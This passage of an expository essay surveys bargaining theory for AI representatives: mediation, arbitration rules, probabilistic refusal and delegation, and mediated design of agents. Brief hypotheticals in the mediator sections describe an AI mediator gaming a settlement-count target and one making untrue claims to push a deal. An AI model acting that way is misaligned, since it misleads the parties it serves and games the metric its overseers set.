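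In *Robust bilateral trade and mediated bargaining*, Copic and Ponsati (2008) look for strategies that each side would still want to follow if it knew the other's limit. Their mediator also keeps offers secret until the two sides' offers are compatible. They find equilibria in which every pair that could gain from trade eventually agrees. In exactly one of these equilibria, each pair divides the gain equally.

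Delay prevents exaggeration in the equal-split equilibrium, but it is expensive. Suppose the largest possible surplus is $200, and a pair with that surplus settles immediately. To make honesty the best choice, a pair with a $100 surplus must wait until the deal has lost half its value, so each side gets the equivalent of $25. Suppose that pair is a seller with a limit of $400 and a buyer with a limit of $500. If the seller claims her limit is $420, the price rises from $450 to $460 and her gain from $50 to $60. But the surplus now appears to be only $80, so the deal comes later, when her $60 is worth just $24.

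Neither model contains a committed type. A seller whose limit really is $490 sends the mediator the same offers as a representative told never to go below $490. Either way, a buyer whose limit is $500 can pay $490 or go without the bicycle.

### The mediator's own interests

These procedures rely on a mediator that will sometimes delay or withhold a deal both sides want, which a kind mediator may find difficult. *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary* (Eilat and Pauzner, 2021) studies a mediator that wants the parties to do well but can't commit in advance. The more it learns about their preferences, the fewer outcomes it can credibly promise, because it will act on what it knows. It therefore lets the parties choose from only a limited set of messages, even though their valuations can vary continuously. It still creates less surplus than a designer who can commit to a rule.

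A mediator paid for each settlement has even more reason to announce every deal it can. In Fanning's model this would remove the noise and make the procedure useless, so he suggests that mediators shouldn't be rewarded for early agreement, which may help explain why they usually charge by the hour. An AI mediator could have the same problem without receiving a fee. If its developers trained it to maximise the number of settlements, or its operator advertised a high settlement rate, it would learn to announce accepted deals immediately. The parties would then learn to stop accepting, even though each announcement would look like a success.

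A commission on the price also gives the mediator a preference about how the gains are divided. *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary* (Yamaguchi, 2025) models an agent who proposes a price that both the seller and the buyer must accept, and who earns a percentage of it. Suppose the seller's limit is either $400 or $460 and the buyer's is either $440 or $500. Ignoring the commission's effect on these limits, the agent will propose either $440 or $500, because a buyer who would accept a price between them would also accept $500, which earns the agent more but leaves that buyer with no gain.

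Such an agent can still be useful. Yamaguchi compares her with a seller who makes the offer himself. In the most efficient equilibrium of that game, the seller always asks for the higher price, so a buyer with the lower limit leaves even when the seller could have sold to him at a profit. If the agent's commission is small enough, she may be willing to propose the lower price, which saves some of these sales. With a large commission, she always proposes the higher price, and the parties do no better than if the seller had made the offer. An unbiased agent does better than a biased one in all these cases.

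Research on international conflict came to the opposite conclusion. According to Yamaguchi, the political scientist Andrew Kydd found in 2003 that a mediator can make conflict less likely only if it is biased. Kydd's mediator has its own information but can help only if the governments believe it. A mediator that only wants peace will warn a government that its rival is ready to fight, whether or not this is true, because the warning encourages concessions. The warning is more convincing from the government's ally, which would rather see the government hold out for more.

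Fanning's mediator doesn't have this problem because it knows only what the parties tell it and never has to vouch for anything. The problem would return if an AI mediator inspected the seller's representative and told the buyer that the representative would never accept less than $75. A mediator that wanted a deal on any terms would say this about a flexible representative too, so the buyer would need to be able to check the evidence himself.

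## Rules for an arbitrator whose decision binds

Two representatives can agree in advance to accept whatever a third party decides. In Fanning's comparison, imposed settlements saved money that mediation would have lost, but he assumed that a committed side had to get its full demand. An arbitrator doesn't have to grant that demand. If it knows there is $100 to divide, it can award $50 to a seller whose representative insisted on $90. Usually it doesn't know the amount, because only the seller knows the least she would take for the bicycle and only the buyer knows the most he would pay.

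### Why no rule makes every worthwhile sale

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked how well any rule could do when both limits are secret. They considered one seller, one object and one buyer, and made three assumptions:

- Each side knows its own limit and treats the other's as a random draw. The two draws are independent.
- The seller's limit could be anywhere in one range and the buyer's anywhere in another, and the two ranges overlap.
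- Both sides are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain in money.

They proved that no rule can then do all of the following:

- make honesty each side's best choice, provided the other side is honest
- give each side, once it knows its own limit, no reason to expect a loss from taking part
- balance its books, so that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays
- transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise

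The theorem covers haggling as well as formal rules. An arbitrator could replace any haggling by asking both sides for their limits, working out where their strategies would have led, and imposing that result. If neither side could gain by changing its strategy in the haggling, neither can gain by lying to the arbitrator. Because of this result, which economists call the revelation principle, Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to study rules under which both sides report honestly.

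The bicycle sale shows why such rules fall short. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $400 to $500, and the arbitrator makes every worthwhile sale. A buyer with a limit of $480 then gets the bicycle 80% of the time. If he claimed that his limit was $479, he would pay what a $479 buyer pays and get the bicycle almost as often, but it would be worth a dollar more to him each time. To give him no reason to lie, the rule must leave him about 80 cents better off, on average, than a $479 buyer. The same argument applies at every dollar down to $400, and adding up these differences shows that a $480 buyer must expect to gain at least $32.

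To keep the buyer honest, the rule must give him at least $16.67 on average over all possible limits. By the same reasoning, it must give the seller at least $16.67 too. Half of all pairings are worth a sale, and those sales create $33.33 on average, which comes to $16.67 per pairing (a sixth of the $100 range). That is only half the minimum the two sides must receive together.

An outsider could pay the difference. For example, the arbitrator could charge the buyer the seller's limit and pay the seller the buyer's limit. Neither side's report would affect its own price, so neither would have a reason to lie. With limits of $420 and $480, the buyer would pay $420, the seller would receive $480, and the outsider would lose $60. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would work, so in this case the outsider must spend as much as the full gain the sales create.

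### Ways around the theorem

The result depends on which limits are possible. If the seller's limit is either $410 or $440 and the buyer's is either $400 or $430, a price of $420 makes every worthwhile sale, and nobody gains by lying. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar example and note that it fails if there is even a small chance of limits throughout the overlapping ranges.

A more practical solution is to have both sides agree to the rule before they learn their limits. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found rules that are honest, efficient and self-financing, but someone who already knows his limit may expect to lose under them. In the bicycle case, such a rule can give each side an average of $8.33. But a buyer whose limit is $400 never gets a bicycle and still pays $8.33 on average, and anyone with a limit below about $441 expects to lose.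 Such a buyer would agree to the rule before learning his limit, but not afterwards. Two companies whose AI representatives will trade thousands of times could agree to such a rule at the start, provided neither can leave when a particular trade looks bad.

The assumption about risk matters too. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that when buyers and sellers want the object more as they get richer, fully efficient trade is possible if their preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information. It also reports that large markets come close to efficiency, and that a third party who knows nothing about the limits can sometimes make full efficiency possible by absorbing the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

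### How much of the gain a rule can save

The arbitrator has to give up some sales unless there is a subsidy or the parties sign early. In the split-the-difference auction, which the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two.

Both sides shade their prices, the seller upward and the buyer downward. A seller who asks for more raises the sale price by half the increase, at some risk of losing the sale. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller whose limit is $*x* above $400 asks for $425 + ⅔*x*, and a buyer whose limit is $*y* above $400 offers about $408.33 + ⅔*y*. If the seller's limit is $420 and the buyer's is $480, they name $438.33 and $461.67 and trade at $450. If the limits are $440 and $460,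 they name $451.67 and $448.33, so they don't trade and lose a joint gain of $20.

The buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. The average gain is $14.06 per pairing, or 9/64 of the $100 range, compared with $16.67 if every worthwhile sale took place. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any voluntary, self-financing procedure produces a higher average gain in this case.

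An arbitrator could do the shading for the parties. It would ask for their true limits, promise to allow a sale only if the buyer's limit was at least $25 above the seller's, and set the price that the auction would have reached. The parties could then safely be honest. But if the seller's limit was $440 and the buyer's was $460, the arbitrator would have to forbid a sale that it knew would help both. If the parties expected it to allow the sale anyway, or expected to trade privately afterwards, they would start shading again.

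A simpler rule is to fix the price in advance. The arbitrator announces $450, and each side says yes or no. Lying can't change the price, so a side that lies can only miss a good sale or end up in a bad one. The two trade when the seller's limit is below $450 and the buyer's is above it, which happens a quarter of the time. Their combined gain from those sales averages $50, so the average over all pairings is $12.50, or an eighth of the range.

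| Rule | Pairings that trade | Average gain per pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale, with a $16.67 subsidy | 50% | $16.67 |
| Split-the-difference auction | 28% | $14.06 |
| Fixed price of $450 | 25% | $12.50 |
| Broker's most profitable rule | 12.5% | $8.33 |

The broker in the last row keeps half of the $8.33. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who controls the only channel for trade earns the most by blocking any sale worth less than $50. An arbitrator run for profit would have a reason to block sales even if it favored neither side.

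The parties gain $1.56 less per pairing with the fixed price than with the auction, but a representative only needs to know its own principal's limit. The auction's equilibrium assumes that each side also knows how likely the other's possible limits are and works out exactly how much to shade its offer. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that when the seller's median limit is below the buyer's, a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains.

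A fixed price also prevents a side from gaining by holding out. If the price is $450 and the seller's representative will take nothing below $490, it doesn't sell. The auction would help it little, since no buyer offers more than $475 in equilibrium, though buyers might offer more if such sellers were common. Under both rules, a stubborn side can block a deal but can't capture most of the gains. But a fixed price doesn't divide each surplus equally. At $450, a seller with a limit of $449 gains $1 while a buyer with a limit of $500 gains $50. Someone also has to choose the price before the parties' limits are known.

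### Myerson's neutral solution

An arbitrator might care how the gain is divided as well as how large it is. In 1984 Myerson extended Nash's solution to bargainers with private information and called the result the neutral bargaining solution.

When both sides know that there is $100 to divide, a coin toss could decide who dictates the terms. The winner would take everything, so each side would expect $50 on average, the same as in Nash's bargaining solution. If the limits are secret, the winner has to guess what the other side will accept. A seller with a limit of $420 would do best to name a price of $460, but would miss a deal with any buyer whose limit was between $420 and $460.

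Myerson assumed as an axiom that such a coin toss is a fair solution if no honest rule could improve on it for everyone. He added two more axioms to cover other cases. One is much like Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. The other requires the solution to stay the same when a problem is restated with different probabilities and utilities rescaled to match. The neutral solutions are those that any theory satisfying these axioms must include.

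The solution is neutral between the seller and the buyer because each has the same chance of dictating. It is also neutral between the different limits each of them might have. A seller with a limit of $410 and one with a limit of $490 would want different procedures, and a seller who argued for the one that suited her would reveal her limit. The rule therefore has to be a compromise among possible sellers as well as between seller and buyer.

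This is a form of symmetry, and it takes each side's limit as given. If the seller has made an enforceable bet that costs her a lot of money if she sells below $490, the theory treats $490 as her limit. Myerson's neutrality keeps the rule from favouring one role over the other, but a principal can still improve its position by creating a limit in this way.

### Splitting the difference

The arbitrator can often estimate a fair division itself, for example from the prices of similar bicycles. The parties will still try to influence it. If it takes the midpoint between their claims, both will claim as much as they can, as they would with a mediator that did the same.

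Bloom, in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, found that human arbitrators tended to split the difference between the parties' final offers, with almost no sign that they systematically took the facts into account, though much of the variation in their decisions remained unexplained. Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, asked practising arbitrators to decide 25 invented cases and found a larger role for the facts. In their model, the award depends on both the offers and the facts, and the arbitrator gives the offers less weight when they are of poorer quality.

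Giving claims less weight reduces the reward for exaggerating but doesn't remove it. If the award is halfway between the arbitrator's own estimate and the midpoint of the claims, a party that demands an extra dollar still gets 25 cents more. The reward disappears only if the arbitrator ignores the claims, but then it can't learn anything from them.

### Choosing one offer whole

In final-offer arbitration, which the economist Carl Stevens proposed in 1966, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer without changing it. It picks the offer closer to its own view of a fair settlement. An extreme offer is risky because it makes the other side's offer more likely to win. Public-sector unions and baseball players in the United States use this method to settle pay disputes.

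Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out what the two sides should offer when they are unsure of the arbitrator's view. Return to the $100 surplus. Let *b* be the share that the seller claims for herself, *a* the share that the buyer offers her, and *m* the midpoint between them. Let *F*(*m*) be the probability that the arbitrator thinks she deserves less than *m*, in which case it picks the buyer's offer. On average the seller gets

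*a* × *F*(*m*) + *b* × (1 − *F*(*m*))

The seller chooses *b* to make this as large as possible, and the buyer chooses *a* to make it as small as possible. If *f*(*m*) is the probability density of the arbitrator's view at the midpoint, their best choices satisfy

1 − *F*(*m*) = (*b* − *a*) × *f*(*m*)/2 and *F*(*m*) = (*b* − *a*) × *f*(*m*)/2

The right-hand sides are the same, so *F*(*m*) must be one half. The midpoint of the two offers is therefore the median of the arbitrator's possible views. Trainor derives the same result in *Final-Offer Arbitration*. The gap between the offers is 1/*f*(*m*), which for a normal distribution is √(2π), or about 2.5, times the standard deviation. If the arbitrator's view is centred on $50 with a standard deviation of $8, the gap is about $20, so the buyer offers about $40 and the seller asks for about $60.

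Neither side gains by moving from these offers. If the seller asked for another dollar, she would get it half the time, an average gain of 50 cents. But the midpoint between the offers would rise by 50 cents, reducing her chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. Since she gets $20 less when she loses, this would also cost her an average of 50 cents.

A committed representative does badly here. Suppose the seller's representative always claims $90 and the buyer's representative knows it. The buyer's best reply is to offer only about $27, because the arbitrator will choose that over $90 about 86% of the time. The seller then averages about $36, compared with $50 if her representative had claimed $60. No deals collapse, because the arbitrator always imposes one of the offers.

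The more predictable the arbitrator is, the closer together the offers are. With a standard deviation of $2, they would be about $47.50 and $52.50. The parties might be able to predict an AI arbitrator exactly by testing a copy of it. In that case, according to Yildiz's *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, both sides offer what the arbitrator considers ideal, a result that the economist Vincent Crawford published in 1979. A representative committed to $90 would then be disastrous for its principal, because the buyer could win with an offer of just over $10.

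The order of the offers can bring back an advantage for the side that goes first. In Yildiz's model, the seller makes her claim first, and the buyer either accepts it or makes a counteroffer. If she rejects the counteroffer, the arbitrator chooses whichever offer has the larger Nash product. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%. If she claims $60, he can offer her slightly more than $40, and she will accept because the arbitrator would choose his offer anyway. Her best opening claim is $52.63, which he accepts. The first proposer gets the same amount in Rubinstein's game when both sides are equally patient, so this kind of arbitration can impose a deadline without changing the result.

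### The cautious side

Final-offer arbitration is a gamble because the arbitrator must pick one side's offer. *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* finds that the more risk-averse side makes the more reasonable offer, so the arbitrator picks it more often. But it also concludes that if the two sides settle beforehand to avoid the gamble, the settlement will favor the less risk-averse side.

In the bicycle example, the effect is small. If the seller is risk-neutral and the buyer's utility is the square root of his share, he offers her about $41, she claims about $60, and the arbitrator picks his offer 52% of the time. He would give her up to about $50.50 to avoid arbitration, or about $53 if the standard deviation of the arbitrator's view were $20 instead of $8. The Nash solution gave her $66.67 against the same buyer.

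Real disputes show a similar pattern. In New Jersey police pay disputes, unions won a large share of final-offer cases, but Ashenfelter and Bloom's *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* concludes that this wasn't because the arbitrators favoured them. The unions appeared to be much more risk-averse than the employers, and pay rises under final-offer arbitration were lower on average than under ordinary arbitration. *Final-offer arbitration and risk aversion in bargaining* (2007) attributes baseball's high rate of settlement before arbitration, over 80%, to risk aversion on at least one side.

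Brams and Merrill later proposed a way to bring the offers together. If the arbitrator's view falls between the two offers, it chooses the closer one. If both offers are on the same side of its view, it imposes its own view (Armstrong 2004). A seller who claims only $51 can still get $65 if the arbitrator thinks she deserves that much, so she loses less by being moderate. *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* shows that the offers of risk-neutral sides converge on the median of the arbitrator's possible views if those views are spread symmetrically around a single peak.

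Economists still disagree about whether final-offer arbitration is better than ordinary arbitration, in which the arbitrator can choose any settlement. Gabuthy (2014) notes that final-offer arbitration does better in models based on Farber's, while ordinary arbitration does better in an analysis by Robert Gibbons. Final-offer arbitration is awkward when a deal has many terms, because the arbitrator can't combine the sensible parts of the two offers. All these methods require an arbitrator that can force a deal on a party that would rather walk away.

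### Refusing part of the time

A rule by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, requires only the power to refuse a deal. It comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Accepting anything above zero encourages greedy offers, while rejecting everything below half discourages them but loses every deal with anyone who offers less, whether from greed or by mistake.

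Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough to make it unprofitable. If $50 is fair and the other side demands $70, that probability is slightly below 5/7, or about 71%. At 70%, the demand earns an average of $49, less than the $50 from a fair demand. For any demand of *D* dollars above $50, the probability is below 50/*D* by a small margin that grows with *D*, so asking for $90 earns less on average than asking for $70.

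Samin argues in *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* that Yudkowsky's rule wastes as little as possible. A reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. That also makes an even split the most profitable offer, but it accepts a $70 demand only 30% of the time, less than half as often as Yudkowsky's rule.

An intermediary could apply the rule for both sides. The parties would agree on a standard of fairness and submit their demands. If one demanded $70 and the other was willing to take $30, the intermediary would approve the deal with 70% probability and otherwise end the negotiation. The intermediary would need a random draw that neither side could manipulate. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand account of an employee who used a ten-sided die to decide whether to stay in his job after an average performance rating. He offered his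 employer a cryptographic commitment to the random number in advance.

An arbitrator's refusal has to be final. Suppose the seller's representative demands $90, which the arbitrator approves 54% of the time, and can ask for $50 if refused. The seller would then average about $72, more than the $50 it would get by asking for that first. A reader of Samin's essay suggested rejecting any later offer that is still unfair, but someone replied that this doesn't help if the later offer is fair, as the $50 offer is. Refusing all later offers removes the incentive to start with an unfair demand, but it also loses good deals when a side comes back for an honest reason, such as a seller whose other buyer has dropped out.

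The rule discourages principals from choosing stubborn representatives, but does little about those already negotiating. A representative committed to $90 averages $48.60, so its principal would have done slightly better with a flexible one. Its opponent averages only $5.40, and the two sides lose 46% of their deals. If the representative is stubborn because of an accident in its training, and nobody will replace it, those losses achieve nothing. The same opponent does far better under final-offer arbitration, but only because the arbitrator can force the committed side to accept.

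Another objection is that both sides can use the same reasoning. A buyer can commit to the rule to get the seller to ask for $50, but a seller can also commit to $70, whatever the buyer does, to get the buyer to give in. One reader of Samin's essay argued that the reasoning supports the buyer's commitment no more than the seller's. An intermediary helps if both principals sign up before choosing their representatives' demands, because then neither can commit first.

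### Honest disagreements about fairness

The rule also penalizes people who aren't trying to exploit anyone. Suppose the seller's representative sincerely follows the Nash solution and claims $66.67 from the cautious buyer, while the intermediary considers $50 fair. The intermediary approves the deal slightly less than 75% of the time. The seller averages just under $50 and the buyer just under $25, so about a quarter of the surplus is lost on average.

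Samin replies that sides with quite different ideas of fairness will still reach a deal most of the time. This is true for modest disagreements, where a demand of $55 fails about 9% of the time and a demand of $60 about 17%. One of his readers doubted that this would hold in real negotiations, since disagreements over complicated packages may be much larger. The two sides could revise their ideas of fairness after each failure, but a side that lowers its standard whenever it meets resistance is easy to exploit.

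An older version of the idea avoids the lottery. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. A side that exaggerates what is fair then loses by it, and two sides that honestly disagree can still make a deal.

In the discussion, a reader took this to its limit by giving each side what the other considers its fair share. The seller would get the $50 that the buyer thinks she deserves, and the buyer would get the $33.33 that she thinks he deserves. The arbitrator could send the remaining $16.67 to a charity neither of them cares about. The seller does about as well as under the lottery, and the buyer gains more than $8. Each side's stated view of fairness affects only what the other side gets, though, so a spiteful representative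 could cut its opponent's share, or threaten to, without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version discourages this by taking a little more from a side the further its claim is from what the other considers fair.

When two sides have different ideas of fairness, both can lose a lot even if each punishes the other only mildly. *Cooperative Oracles* gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation would earn each player 1. Each player thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8, and wants the other to lose 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each of them about 0.77. Without the punishment each would get 0.8, so most of the loss comes from the disagreement. They would have done much better by agreeing on a common standard before starting, which an arbitrator can require.

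### Calling in a judge

Representatives who refuse to be bound at the outset may still be able to take the dispute to a court or an arbitrator later. Ekmekci and Zhang (2025) add this possibility to Abreu and Gul's model in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*. Their committed types have justified claims, which the court or arbitrator upholds against an opponent whose claim is unjustified. Flexible types have unjustified claims but can bluff.

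Most of the analysis lets only one side, say the seller, call the judge. If her claim is justified, she gets chances to call the judge at random times, for example when evidence turns up, and always takes them. If it is unjustified, she can threaten to call the judge whenever she likes. The buyer must then either give in or let the judge decide.

Suppose both sides have demanded $70, so that $40 is in dispute. The seller pays $12 to challenge the buyer before a judge, the buyer pays $12 to answer, and the judge never upholds an unjustified seller's claim. In equilibrium, an unjustified seller bluffs just often enough that 70% of challenges come from justified sellers. A flexible buyer gives in to some challenges and contests others. Once the probability that the buyer is justified reaches 70%, an unjustified seller stops bluffing because it is no longer profitable.

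Access to the judge can hurt the seller because the buyer notices when she doesn't use it. A seller with a justified claim would probably have called the judge by now, so each day without a call makes her claim look weaker. Waiting makes it look stronger only if unjustified sellers bluff more often than justified ones make genuine challenges, which happens in this example once she has at least a 70% chance of being justified. With these costs and very frequent opportunities to call the judge, an unjustified seller never gains from having access. If answering cost the buyer $24, an unjustified seller would gain if her chance of being justified started between 40% and 70% and the buyer's was below 70%.

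When justified claims are very rare and many different demands are possible, the division depends on very little. The seller's share approaches

*r*₂/(max(*r*₁, *γ*) + *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two sides' discount rates and *γ* is the rate at which a justified seller gets opportunities to call the judge. If both discount rates are 10% a day and *γ* is 10% or less, she gets $50, as she would without a judge. If *γ* is 30%, she gets $25. The judge's costs and the way it decides between two unjustified claims don't matter.

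The buyer gets this advantage by making an extreme demand. When more money is in dispute, both sides concede more slowly, and the seller's failure to call the judge counts more heavily against her. In Abreu and Gul's model, by contrast, a modest demand strengthens a side's position. Easy access to a judge could therefore encourage the extreme claims that an arbitrator is supposed to discourage.

The buyer can also promise in advance to let the judge decide every challenge. This stops an unjustified seller from bluffing, but when the seller is justified, the buyer pays to go before the judge and loses. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the promise can help a buyer with a weak reputation but hurts one whose reputation is already strong enough to deter bluffs.

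The model leaves out stubborn representatives whose claims the judge would reject. A judge who rules on the merits would be more useful against them than the results suggest.

If both sides can call the judge, the results are similar as long as at least one of them gets the chance to do so less often than it would concede in Abreu and Gul's model. If both get the chance more often than that, wasteful delays return even when almost nobody has a justified claim. Ekmekci and Zhang conclude that making outside resolution more convenient may be counterproductive. Agreeing to go to arbitration automatically on a fixed date would avoid part of the problem, since neither side would reveal anything by not asking for it.

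## Why principals send tough representatives

A representative may be stubborn because of an accident in its training, but a principal can also choose a stubborn one on purpose. Schelling explained how a principal can gain by giving up the ability to concede. If the seller of the bicycle negotiates for herself, the buyer knows that she can always lower her price. If she sends a representative with instructions that the buyer can see and nobody can change in time, he has to meet her price or go without.

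Representatives can also have reasons of their own to stand firm. In Schelling's example of car insurance, a driver settling a claim may not find it worthwhile to carry out a threat to sue, but an insurance company has to protect its reputation in later claims, so its threats are more believable. A company that sells AI negotiators may have a similar incentive, since customers won't want a system known for giving in.

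### When both sides can choose

Suppose two AI systems are on the market, one flexible and one committed to getting $90 of the $100. Each principal picks one without seeing the other's choice. A flexible system gives in once it recognises a committed one. The table shows the seller's gain first.

| | Buyer sends flexible | Buyer sends committed |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sends flexible | $50, $50 | $10, $90 |
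| Seller sends committed | $90, $10 | $0, $0 |

The seller should send the committed system if she expects a flexible opponent, but send the flexible system and take the $10 if she expects a committed one. The game therefore has two lopsided equilibria, and a principal who could choose first and let the other see the choice would get the $90.

In another equilibrium, both principals follow the same strategy. Each sends the committed system 80% of the time, so the other does equally well with either system. Each principal then expects $18, and 64% of deals fail. If the committed system demanded only $70, each would send it 40% of the time and expect $42.

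In a model by the economist Rasmusen, toughness is a matter of degree. A tougher side gets a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely, and the side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown. If the seller stands to get $60 of a $100 gain, an extra percentage point of risk costs her 60 cents and the buyer only 40 cents, so he has more reason to be tougher. This moves the shares towards an even split, unless one side has more bargaining strength from the start.

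Toughness can waste gains even when the two sides split them evenly. Suppose they are dividing $100 and each chooses a level of toughness. Their shares are proportional to the levels they choose, and the chance of breakdown is the sum of the two levels. Each side then chooses 25%, half the deals fail, and each side averages $25.

### Misreported preferences

When a mediator uses the Nash solution, a principal can get a similar advantage by pretending not to fear losing the deal. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) works out what happens when both sides do this.

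Suppose the seller reports a utility of *s*^*p* and the buyer reports *b*^*q*, where a smaller exponent means more caution. The Nash solution then gives the seller a fraction *p*/(*p* + *q*) of the money. Her share rises with *p* whatever the buyer reports, so she should report the largest *p* allowed. If neither side may claim to enjoy risk, the largest exponent is 1, so both report 1 and get $50 each, however cautious they really are. The cautious buyer got only $33.33 when both sides were honest.

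This result depends on the limit on what the parties can claim. If the seller alone could report *s*², she would get $66.67, assuming the mediator considered only definite divisions, not lotteries. Reviewing this work in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, Segendorff (1998) notes that the economist Dallas Burtraw allowed a wider range of reports and found many equilibria instead of one.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) extended the analysis to several goods, and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as well as Nash's. For a large class of bargaining rules, when both sides claim that each extra unit of a good is worth as much to them as the last, the equilibria include the divisions a market would produce if each side started with half of everything. Such a market would give Ruth the car and Tom the piano and savings, as would the Nash solution if they were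 honest.

A principal can get the same benefit without lying by sending a representative that really doesn't mind losing the deal. The representative can then answer all the mediator's questions truthfully, so a mediator that checks only for false reports will find nothing wrong.

### Representatives as threats

Segendorff studies two nations that bargain over a public good, such as cutting carbon emissions. Each nation divides fixed resources between the public good and something only its own citizens enjoy, such as health care. In each nation, one person, the principal, can appoint any citizen, including herself, to negotiate. The appointee earns a flat wage, so he bargains according to his own tastes. The talks end in the Nash solution for the two appointees.

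In the first version, the appointees can only negotiate. If the talks fail, each principal decides what her own nation will do. Both principals do better than they would without talks, because each could always appoint herself. But in equilibrium they never both appoint themselves, and at least one is worse off than if both had.

In the second version, the appointees also decide what their nations do if the talks fail. A principal now always benefits from appointing someone who cares more about health care than she does. He would cut emissions less if the talks failed, which makes failure worse for the other nation and pushes its appointee to concede more. When both principals do this, the agreed cuts are smaller than those they would have negotiated themselves. Both principals always do worse than in the first version, and they may do worse than without any talks.

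An AI representative has the second kind of authority if it can end talks for good or start a lawsuit when they fail. Segendorff's results suggest that both principals should keep that power for themselves. But each would prefer to be the only one who delegates it, so they might need a mediator or a contract to stop either from doing so.

Delegation can also end well. Segendorff cites work by Fershtman and colleagues in which principals can write almost any contract with their representatives, and suitable contracts can make any cooperative result of direct bargaining the only equilibrium.

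### Mediating the choice of representative

A third party could try to influence which representatives the principals send. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose this for AI systems in their 2026 position paper, *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. They treat the choice of model, prompt, tools and training as a game the principals play before the negotiation.

In the main example, two companies negotiate a contract. Each chooses an expensive, strong model or a cheap one, and the second company can also buy a tool that looks up market prices. The cheap model is always better for the first company, and the cheap model with the tool is always better for the second.

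| Representatives | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool (equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both companies would prefer strong models and no tool to the equilibrium, but neither can bring about that outcome alone. The tool causes most of the loss. It costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the joint surplus, but it moves about 8% of that surplus from the first company to the second. When both use cheap models, buying the tool raises the second company's payoff by 0.05 and lowers the first's by 0.72.

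If the platform bans the tool, both companies still choose cheap models and the total rises to 8.47. This is the largest of the three totals, but it is also the most unequally divided. The companies got the same amount before the ban, but afterwards the first gets 0.77 more than the second, which is slightly worse off than before.

Mediators can also promise payments. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two companies must choose a format for their AI systems to communicate in. If both choose free-form language, the first gets 5 and the second 3. If both choose a structured format, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to a company that chooses free-form language when the other doesn't. Free-form language is then the best choice whatever the other company does, so both choose it and the mediator never pays. The mediator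 could instead toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both. Neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation, and each would get 4 on average.

The bicycle sale is harder because it is not an equilibrium for both principals to send flexible representatives, so a non-binding promise can't produce an even split. Banning the committed system would work. A fine of more than $40 for using it would also work, and nobody would have to pay it. Either way, the mediator would need to be able to recognise a committed system and have some power over the principals.

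The mediator would not need this power if it tossed a coin and recommended the committed system to the winner and the flexible one to the loser. Each principal does best by following the advice if the other does, so no deals fail and each gets $50 on average. Each sale would still be split $90 to $10, which might suit two companies that trade every day but not someone buying one bicycle.

### A catalogue of 13 models

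Madmon and Tennenholtz also use results from GLEE, a collection of economic games played by real language models. The results come from games in which two models take turns making offers. Alice and Bob each choose from 13 models, and their payoffs are averages over dozens of settings that differ in features such as patience and information. The models named in the results date from 2024 and early 2025.

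Without mediation, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. She gets 0.047 and he gets 0.026. If the platform allows only Google's Gemini models, excluding the old Gemini 1.5 Flash, the equilibrium total rises by about 11%. If the platform also allows Gemini 1.5 Flash, there is another equilibrium in which both choose it and the total is lower than with no restriction, so adding that one model could make the restriction harmful.

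Conditional vouchers raise the total by about 30%. The platform recommends a pair of models, picked at random with odds set in advance, and gives vouchers such as computing credits if both sides follow the recommendation. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original total, so the net gain is closer to 20%.

These gains are all in total welfare. Alice got nearly two thirds of the total before mediation, and a higher total could make her share larger or smaller. Madmon and Tennenholtz say a mediator could use the same methods to minimise the squared difference between the two payoffs, or to maximise their product. These aims conflict in the contract example, where the companies get equal amounts in the original equilibrium but banning the tool gives a higher product. A mediator that minimised only the difference would also rather give both sides nothing than split $100 into $60 and $40.

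Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can hurt a side that does well without it, and that this side may call the change unfair. They suggest requiring that no side end up worse off, or penalising large losses to any one side. The first requirement would rule out their own ban on the price tool, which leaves the second company 0.05 worse off. It would also protect a seller who already gets $90 by sending a committed representative.

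### Commitments before the talks

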